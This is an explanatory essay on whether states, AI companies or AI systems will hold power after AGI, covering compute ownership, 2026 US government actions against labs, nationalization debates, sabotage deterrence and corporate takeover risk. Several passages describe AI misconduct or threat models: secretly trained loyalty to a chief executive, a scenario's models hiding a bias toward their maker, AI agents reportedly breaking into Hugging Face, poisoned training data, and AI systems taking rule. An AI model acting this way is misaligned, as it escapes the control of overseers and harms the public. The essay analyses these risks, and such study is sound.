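# Will nation-states remain the main centers of power after AGI?

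## What the question means and who holds power now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. People who expect it to arrive disagree about who will hold power afterwards. Some think governments will take charge of the technology. Others think the companies that build it will become more powerful than governments, or that a handful of people, or the AI systems themselves, will end up in command. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as who owns the chips and how fast AI will improve, but a surprising amount is about what the terms mean.

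Definitions of AGI vary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of what might happen if the US government ran AGI development itself, sets a high bar, requiring AI to match or exceed human capabilities in all cognitive areas. According to a brief for a UN-linked panel of experts, quoted by David Wood on dw2blog, there is no universally accepted definition, but most experts would agree on a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems. Autonomy matters here because an AI that acts on its own could come to hold power itself, while one that only works on request adds to the power of whoever makes the requests.

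Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI and means AI far better than the best humans in almost every field. Many leaders of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) believe models will keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that if they are right, superintelligence could come within three to five years. Other researchers are more skeptical.

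The usual definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described it in a 1919 lecture, *Politics as a Vocation*, as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A mafia uses force, but few people accept its right to do so. A security guard has that right only because the state grants it. A government in exile may have a good legal claim to the monopoly, but it does not meet the definition because its claim does not succeed. A nation-state is a state in Weber's sense whose government also claims to act for a particular people. Other forms of political organization, such as the city-states of northern Italy, came before the nation-state, and it may not be the last.

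### What counts as a center of power

Weber's definition leaves out money and knowledge, so a government could keep its monopoly on force while somebody else made most of the decisions that shape its people's lives. A stricter concept, the center of power, helps identify such cases. A center of power is an actor that can make others comply, can pay for what it wants, and answers to nobody who can overrule it. A rich company with no police can't make others comply. A rebel army with no income can coerce people for a while, but it can't keep paying its soldiers. The government of Texas has police and a large budget, but federal law overrides state law.

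The last of these marks is a matter of degree. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government. Courts overrule presidents, and finance ministers worry about how bond markets will react. In practice, an actor has this mark if nobody can reliably reverse its decisions on the matters it cares about most.

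"Will nation-states remain the main centers of power?" then turns out to be three questions:

- Will states survive in law, with their borders, flags and seats at the UN?
- Will they make the decisions that matter?
- Will many states do so, or only one or two?

People who seem to disagree about whether nation-states will remain the main centers of power are often answering different questions. An invented scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how much the answers can differ. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists. The US government responds by merging all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives, on which Apex gets three of nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems,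 the council's economic models forecast that blocking it would cause a collapse and put China ahead, and the plan fails. Those models run on Apex's technology and have a hidden bias toward Apex. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated.

In that story, every state survives in law. The US government looks stronger than ever because it has effectively nationalized an industry, yet its president can't stop a merger. Most other countries no longer matter much. Someone who only counted the surviving states would conclude that nation-states came through AGI very well.

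### States and AI companies compared

Governments have far more coercive power than AI companies. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, plus courts, prisons and a tax service. No AI company has anything comparable. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers AGI projects run by a private company, a single government or a consortium of governments. It rates the company least likely to become a world government in practice, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power and can monitor it.

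A company can still coerce a state by refusing service. Segal warns that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules, and could set technical standards that limit what regulators can do. This leverage depends largely on the state involved, since the US government can still subpoena a company that could bring a small country's ministries to a halt.

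The companies look most like states in their finances. The figures below come from the US Treasury, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Segal, and Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running tally of what the largest technology firms spend on buildings, chips and other equipment.

| Spending | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government, all purposes | about $7 trillion | fiscal 2025 | US Treasury |
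| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, capital spending | $720–740 billion | 2026, company guidance | Fitzgerald |
| China's military | about $314 billion | 2024 | SIPRI |
| US private investment in AI | over $109 billion | 2024 | Segal |
| US government, nondefense AI research and development | about $3.3 billion | fiscal 2025 | Segal |

The bottom two rows are the comparison people usually quote, and they put private money ahead by about 33 to 1. The ratio overstates the gap in research effort. It leaves out whatever the Pentagon spends on AI, and it sets public research grants against private investment of every kind. It is also out of date, because private spending has exploded since. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the four companies' capital spending at nearly three times its level of two years earlier. In the third quarter of 2026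 alone, by Fitzgerald's count, they spent over $210 billion, 84% of what they had spent in the whole of 2024. (Not all of that is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses.)

Four companies are spending more than twice as much on equipment as China was spending on its armed forces two years earlier. The US government still spends nearly ten times as much as they do, though law already commits most of its budget to pensions, health care and interest. The companies have more freedom to move money quickly, but they can't compel anyone to provide it. The government can raise taxes, including on them, whereas Chang describes investors watching closely for when all this building starts to pay off. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns even 1%.

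Another source of power is compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Counting by country, Segal puts the United States' share of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (linked banks of processors that run AI) at about 75% and China's at 15%, as of May 2025. The two measures aren't exactly comparable, since an American company can own a data center in Norway or the Gulf. China's share is also uncertain because Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled chips. But there is little sign that China is closing the gap in the size of individual data centers. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* listed a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7% of the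 capacity of the world's largest.

Five American companies control most of the hardware on which AGI would run. This could mean that power is moving from states to firms, or from most states to the United States. Some of the companies closest to AGI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rely heavily on other firms' data centers. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier developers, though their share may grow a lot within a few years.

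The best recent evidence on the third mark, who can overrule whom, is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In late 2025 and early 2026 they fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Segal reads this as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. At the same time, the US military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, to support operations in Iran. Only a state can issue such a designation, and Anthropic had no comparable way to retaliate. But the Pentagon wasn't fully in command either, because it was still using a blacklisted supplier's product in the middle of a war. Segal concludes that whether firms or the state should govern AI is still an open question. Of the three marks, the US government meets the first two easily and the third with some difficulty, while the companies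 meet only the one on money.

### Middle powers and sovereign AI

That American quarrel is irrelevant to most of the world's governments, because they own neither the companies nor the chips. Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle AI powers. Many of them are now pursuing sovereign AI, which means trying to control the AI, chips and data centers they depend on.

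One reason is fear of a cut-off, and another is bargaining power. In an interview summarized by Tom Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that once frontier AI becomes a basic input to the economy, the countries that own it will keep pulling ahead while everyone else remains a customer. If the dominant power then wanted a customer's land, a military base or a mineral deposit, a country with no economic leverage could do very little about it. Leicht also thinks that countries without frontier models will by default bear all the risks of AI and get few of the benefits.

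The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The mission subsidizes computing time for Indian researchers and start-ups. By late 2025 the government counted some 38,000 processors on offer, at around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The mission also backs Indian companies, such as Sarvam AI in Bengaluru, that train models for Indian languages.

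This gives Indian firms cheap access and keeps the models they train under Indian law. If a foreign supplier withdrew, the chips already in Indian data centers would presumably keep running. Access to the next generation of chips is less secure, because most of the processors are Nvidia's, designed in the United States, made in Taiwan and subject to US export law. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before the caps took effect. India never lost any access, but Washington twice changed the rules it had to plan around in four months.

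The mission is also small compared with what the largest companies spend. Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fitzgerald, so the mission's entire five-year budget would cover about two days of it. Segal doubts that middle powers can achieve this kind of sovereignty if the best models continue to require enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital, and doubts it even more if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Middle powers hope that spreading AI through an economy will matter as much as inventing it. If they are right, a program like India's is money well spent, but it would offer only limited protection if the best models confer a decisive lead.

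### Who should govern AGI

Views on what to do about this vary just as widely. Daniel Faggella has asked a dozen or so guests the question in "AGI Governance", a series on the podcast The Trajectory. His own interest is in what kind of "worthy successor" might one day take over from humanity.

Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, would start AI governance with companies. In The Trajectory's *Co-Evolution with AI* (2025), Mundie and Faggella explore how governance could grow out of commercial pressure and cooperation between firms in different countries, with regulators following later. Mundie still wants governments involved at some stage. Earlier that year, in Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), he called for industry and government leaders to agree on something like a treaty. He has also suggested, on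 the podcast 3 Takeaways, that AI may be a better tool for working out the rules than anything humans have built so far, which would mean AI helping to write the rules that govern it.

Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argues in The Trajectory's *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination* (2026) that a technology conferring new power sets off a race to exploit it, and that without coordination such races tend to end in harm. Because commercial pressure helps drive the race, his argument is a reason to doubt the commercial route.

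The computer scientist Stuart Russell concludes that governments must set and enforce red lines. In The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI* (2025), he compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if nobody raced. The standard solution is an enforcer who penalizes racing. A state can do this within its borders, but no such enforcer exists between countries, which may be why Russell would begin with principles that governments already share and leave the harder problems for later. Xue Lan, a Chinese scholar of public policy, relies less on any one enforcer. In The Trajectory's *A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination*, Xue describes an adaptive network in which the UN sets frameworks among nations while companies, safety institutes and industry associations do much of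 the rest.

How far states can bind one another depends largely on whether they want what they would be giving up. Irakli Beridze, who directs a UN center on AI and robotics, is doubtful, telling Faggella that chemical weapons were narrow, outdated and in the end unwanted, whereas everybody wants advanced AI. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI and another guest on the series, thinks superintelligence is different, arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Both could be right if governments come to see superintelligence as dangerous and ordinary AI as desirable, and if they can agree on how to distinguish the two.

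These are proposals about who *should* govern AGI, and even Mundie's depends on governments being strong enough to keep an agreement. Forecasts of who *will* hold power rest on fewer assumptions. One view is that states will take control of AGI. A rival view is that power will move to the AI companies, or away from any center. The most radical views are that states will stop needing their people, or that AI systems will rule.

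## The view that states will take control of AGI

The best-known forecast that governments will take charge of AGI comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He would welcome this, with misgivings, but his main claim is that it will happen whether or not people want it to.

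### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument begins with military power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence soon after AGI, because AI systems would by then be doing the AI research. A country with superintelligence could design new weapons, break into its enemies' computers and perhaps destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike. He thinks the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war.

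A trained model is a file of numbers (its weights), and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could stop China's intelligence service from stealing the weights if that became its top priority. Good enough security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work in rooms built for classified material and physical protection of the data centers, and only a government can provide some of these. He thinks this alone is sufficient reason for a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a project, concludes that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab already.

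Aschenbrenner also argues that a chief executive with sole command of a superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, so officials who understood the technology would not leave it in private hands. He trusts the state more because its checks on power are long established. The US military already has the means to seize power, but laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented it.

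He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, rather than be seized by force, and to work for the Pentagon somewhat as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. The government would act late and then very fast, as it did with Covid in 2020, when Congress went from near indifference to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks.

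The first two steps give a government strong reasons to want control, but they don't show that it would get control in time, or that it would run the labs rather than guard them. Aschenbrenner's own example of the atomic bomb shows how slowly a government can act. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000, and the full effort began only in December 1941. A two-year delay was acceptable with the bomb, but it might be too long if AGI turns into superintelligence within a year, as Aschenbrenner expects.

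*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 reply, objects that his forecast helps cause the dangerous race rather than describing it, because officials who hear that AI is a matter of national survival will treat it as one. This may be a good reason not to spread the idea, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. If anything, the officials' reaction makes state control more likely.

### Karp's case, and China's model

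Alex Karp runs Palantir, a software company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley grew up on government money and owes the country help with its defense. In remarks from March 2026 quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Karp warned that the industry would end up nationalized if it took everyone's white-collar jobs and also let down the military. By June, Fortune (2026) reported, he was telling other executives that supporters of nationalization had the momentum.

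Palantir profits from the cooperation Karp recommends, but his political reasoning is sound enough. A company that has alienated both voters and generals will have few defenders when the state tries to take control of it. This reasoning also implies that a government can get what it wants without acting, as long as companies believe it might act.

In China the state's lead is more explicit. Private companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot build the models, but the government sets national plans for the industry. Since 2023, developers have also had to register chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. On October 16, 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying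 restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

Even China, the standard example of state-led AI, relies more on granting permission than on ownership. The draft would let Beijing decide which technologies leave the country, but companies would still decide most of what to build. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

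### What the US government did in 2026

The US government had used the same tool four months earlier. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

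The withdrawal is the clearest case so far of a state commanding a frontier AI company. One department took a leading lab's best products off the market for 19 days without a vote in Congress. The GPT-5.6 case is weaker evidence because a company may have its own reasons to go slowly, but a request from a government with that power is hard to refuse.

The executive order matters because early access lets the government object to a model before its public release, rather than only react afterward. The companies still aren't entirely sure what the government expects of them. In August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up the confusion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. In October the White House set up a body to police AI developers, which suggests that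 it expects to keep intervening.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted not only a veto but also the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, without the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the courts have so far split on the designations. On August 27, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), federal judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. Lin noted that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

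Four weeks later an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that a product that may refuse its user's orders can be a security risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way had also left officials unsure that it would work when they needed it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because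 it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither decision gave the Pentagon what it first asked for, which was Claude without Anthropic's two limits. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing but could not make it comply. Anthropic's one victory came when it persuaded one part of the state, a federal judge, to restrain another.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over a July break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Lawsuits are slow, and OpenAI can keep operating in the meantime. But if California wins, a court can impose costs that OpenAI has no legal right to refuse.

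Nearly all of these actions stopped a company from doing something or penalized it afterwards. None let officials choose what a lab trains next, appoint its managers or take its weights. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. The events of 2026 support this, since the US government gained much of a regulator's power over frontier AI but very little of an owner's. The government's growing involvement fits Aschenbrenner's forecast. The merged national lab he predicted has not appeared, though his deadline is still one to two years away.

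### The argument over nationalization

In June 2026, American politicians began to debate whether the government should go further. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that it own half of the large AI companies. Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes, but David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake (Techdirt, 2026, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*). A stake of that size would bring in money if the company prospered but would not, by itself, let the government give the company orders.

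In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for full nationalization. He argues that a few untrustworthy billionaires control a technology that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone, and that their companies are helping to write the rules that would bind them. He cites a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. When readers mistook his column for a call to bail the companies out, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He calls nationalization a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act to carry it out.

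The Defense Production Act probably doesn't give the president enough power to nationalize an AI company. The act, passed in 1950, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, which is far less power than owning the company. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorized the seizure. A president who tried to confiscate an AI company would immediately face that precedent. Nationalization would be much easier to defend if Congress authorized it and the government paid a fair price.

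The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders suggest a less confrontational way for the state to take over. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that the government step in if investors lose faith in the companies, and run their models for democratic ends instead of profit. The government would presumably pay less for them then. But a government that waited for a collapse would take control because AI had disappointed the markets, which is roughly the opposite of the emergency that Aschenbrenner foresees.

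Adam Thierer opposes all of this in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He objects to partial government stakes as well as outright ownership. He thinks officials would choose which companies succeed, and companies would compete for officials' favor instead of for customers. His historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airline routes and fares. Its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, helped to abolish it after concluding that the industry had captured it. The Trump administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois, and Thierer worries that a similar share in an AI company could give officials influence over speech through its models' output.

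The steel example shows that a small holding with the right powers attached can give a government real control. Thierer is less convincing on security. The record of airlines and broadcasters is weak evidence about a technology that might decide wars, and no government leaves nuclear weapons to the market. He and Ackerman fear much the same thing, a merger of the state with the AI companies. Ackerman thinks it is already happening on the companies' terms, and Thierer thinks nationalization would complete it.

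### What happens if a state succeeds

If Aschenbrenner is right and the US government gets superintelligence first, it could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. An actor that fully used this advantage could create what he calls a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the highest level. Other countries might keep their flags and parliaments, but like Texas, they would be subject to a higher authority. The view that states will control AGI would then be true of only one of the world's roughly two hundred states.

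*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) Nuclear weapons protect a country only if enough of them survive a first strike to hit back. AI might leave a rival with little deterrent by locating submarines and mobile launchers that are now hard to find, or by making missile defense reliable. A lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could cripple power grids, would make its owner much stronger but leave the rival's deterrent intact.

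History gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AGI would let one state dominate the world. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not come to rule the world, partly because it had few bombs and little desire for another war. The reply is that superintelligence would speed up the invention of every later weapon, so the lead could keep growing instead of closing in four years. That depends on how quickly inventions made in a data center can be turned into hardware, which nobody knows.

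### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The leading state could dominate the others if it kept control of its superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Other states therefore have a motive to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the leading state, knowing this, has a reason not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

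The threats form a ladder:

1. Spies learn what a rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly damage it, for example by corrupting training data so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks hit power plants or the cooling of the chips.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Data centers are harder to defend than to attack. Those above ground can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike during construction. To keep the standoff stable, the three propose that states explain the escalation ladder to one another, build data centers far from cities and accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. If all this works, no state gets a monopoly and the state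 system survives, though only a few states can make the threat of sabotage.

It's a clever idea, and I would say less robust than its nuclear model.

The nuclear model fits AGI imperfectly, first because AI progress is harder to detect. Satellites would spot a giant compound in the desert, but not a better training method running in an ordinary data center next to chips that serve a chatbot. The plan relies on spies, who could get into most companies through a single flaw in Slack or the iPhone. But Aschenbrenner wants the government to close such holes, and the better a state protects its lab from theft, the harder it is for rivals to know what the lab is doing.

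It is also unclear when to strike, because AI improves gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear test. Hendrycks and colleagues place the danger point at AI research that runs without human help. AI already does part of the labs' research, so there may be no obvious day on which to act. If full automation made progress ten times faster, a government that spent a month debating whether a rival had achieved it would then face ten months' worth of advances at the old pace.

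The worst problem with sabotage is that it may escalate. If the victim mistakes it for a software bug, it slows the project but deters nobody, while an attack that everyone can see may start a war. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls the standoff a profoundly uneasy balance for this reason. States also sometimes back down. The US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but held off, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

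### Joint control instead of a race

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the main reason for a national race to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. A government would race because it believes superintelligence brings decisive military power. If its rivals believe that too, they will see the race as a threat to their survival and may attack. Rushing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. If the winner does keep control, the few officials in charge will hold more power than any court or legislature can check, so winning could end democracy in a democratic country.

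Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back from building AGI if it could be sure the others were holding back too. Stuart Russell instead compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government gains by cheating even if the others hold back. Inspections can provide the assurance needed in a trust dilemma, but only enforcement can stop a government that gains by cheating. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on governments taking the risk of losing control of AGI seriously. A government that put this risk at 1% and expected the winner to dominate the world would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

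States could instead build AGI jointly, much as European states run the particle physics laboratory CERN. No member could then use a lead against the others. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in this than in a national project. They compare it to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. A joint laboratory would itself be a center of power, and its members would have to decide who commands it.

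A less demanding option is an inspection agency. Countries would keep their own AI industries and let outsiders check them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but keep today's safe applications available. Large training runs need large buildings full of chips, and inspectors can count the chips. Research is harder to police because much of it happens in people's heads.

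The most detailed proposal is "Plan A" in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each of the two countries deliberately leaves its computing hardware vulnerable to destruction by the other. The group recommends this plan but does not consider it the most likely future.

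Plan A keeps the threat behind MAIM but addresses its weakest point, since rivals can read public research without having to steal it. In return, the United States would give up its lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Beijing would want access to the algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would be least willing to give. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections can't settle this dispute, because it is about who ends up ahead. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

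## The view that power will move to AI companies or away from any center

A deal between Washington and Beijing would achieve little if either government couldn't make its AI companies comply with it. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, has argued since 2021 that a handful of technology companies are taking power from states. He calls the result a "technopolar" world.

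In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer argues that the companies hold power in digital space because they built it, write its rules, and run the algorithms that determine what people see there. His main example is January 2021. After a mob attacked the US Capitol, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used, while Congress and the courts did nothing. Later events weaken the example. Trump has returned to both platforms and to the White House, and in January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the ban.

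By 2025 Bremmer had a better example of corporate power. Elon Musk's company SpaceX had kept Ukraine online in 2022 with its Starlink satellites, but Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. According to GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, even the Pentagon couldn't change his mind. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. But Bremmer now thought that companies and states were merging. In his view, the state controlled the companies in China, while technology leaders were capturing the state in the United States. His main example was again Musk, who had spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and then received sweeping authority over federal agencies.

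Within weeks Musk had left the government and fallen out with Trump, who threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. Musk announced that SpaceX would retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, then took it back the same day. Both men had leverage, but Musk's power inside the government lasted only as long as Trump wanted it to.

Other critics worry less about who would win such a fight than about who can hold the companies to account. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the promise of AGI shuts down debate, because almost any demand for land, electricity or lenient rules seems minor in comparison. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares the companies to colonial empires and argues that they employ or fund so many AI researchers that the public learns about AI largely from people with a stake in it. The philosopher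 Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue in a 2024 paper on the ideologies behind AGI that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it is for.

Hao's point matters most for who can overrule whom, because a regulator who depends on a company's experts will struggle to contradict them. But none of these arguments implies that a company could defy a determined government.

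### Could a company overpower a nation?

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and risk, thinks one could. The argument starts from the idea that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already need it to find and fix security holes fast enough, and auditors, police and armies may come to need it too. Relying on AI in this way is less dangerous while several companies sell models of similar quality, since a government can use one company's AI to check another's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years.

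Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leading company might need only a few months to build an AI that no other system can check. People might then have to rely on a single AI, such as Claude, to protect them from that same AI. If the company sold its AI to the army and the police, it could secretly train the AI to obey the company's chief executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls this danger secret loyalty. If the company kept the AI for itself, it might develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

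In a hypothetical example, company A is three months ahead of company B when A's AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster. By the time B reaches the same point three months later, A has made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. That is roughly the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a lead that customers had barely noticed has grown to a full generation of the technology.

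The example assumes that the speed-up arrives all at once, that B can't buy, copy or steal A's model in the meantime, and that nothing else holds research back. The last assumption is the shakiest, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and an AI that has ideas ten times faster doesn't get ten times as many chips. If progress only doubled in speed, A's lead would amount to six months of progress at the old pace. Forethought lists this kind of outcome among the possibilities after AGI, with bottlenecks severely slowing progress and competitors soon catching up. But the speed-up might also keep growing after the first three months, in which case 30 months would be an underestimate. Either way, the figure measures only progress in AI research, and weapons still have to be manufactured.

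Cotra doubts that governments can solve the problem by keeping several companies level, since a tighter race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. She suggests two rules instead:

- A company must sell to anyone any model that it uses internally.
- A company must train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this.

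Outside inspectors would have to verify compliance with both rules. The first would stop a company from amassing better AI for its own use, but a company with a model too dangerous to sell would also have to stop using it, even to fix security holes. The second would allow the company to sell the model but would restrict the model's loyalties, so it depends on inspectors being able to detect a loyalty that someone has deliberately hidden.

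Cotra's critics can reply that a company's data centers sit on a state's territory and its staff live under that state's laws, as Bremmer concedes. A government can cut off the electricity, arrest the managers and seize the chips. The US government used much milder powers in June 2026, when it took Anthropic's two best models off the market with an export-control order.

It's a strong reply, but it requires officials to notice what is happening and act before the company becomes too powerful. In the example, they have about three months. The government must also be able to manage without the company. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it was blacklisting Claude's maker, and an army that ran entirely on one company's AI would find it much harder to send soldiers against that company. To keep that option, a government would need a second supplier of comparable quality, or its own copy of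 the model and people who knew how to run it.

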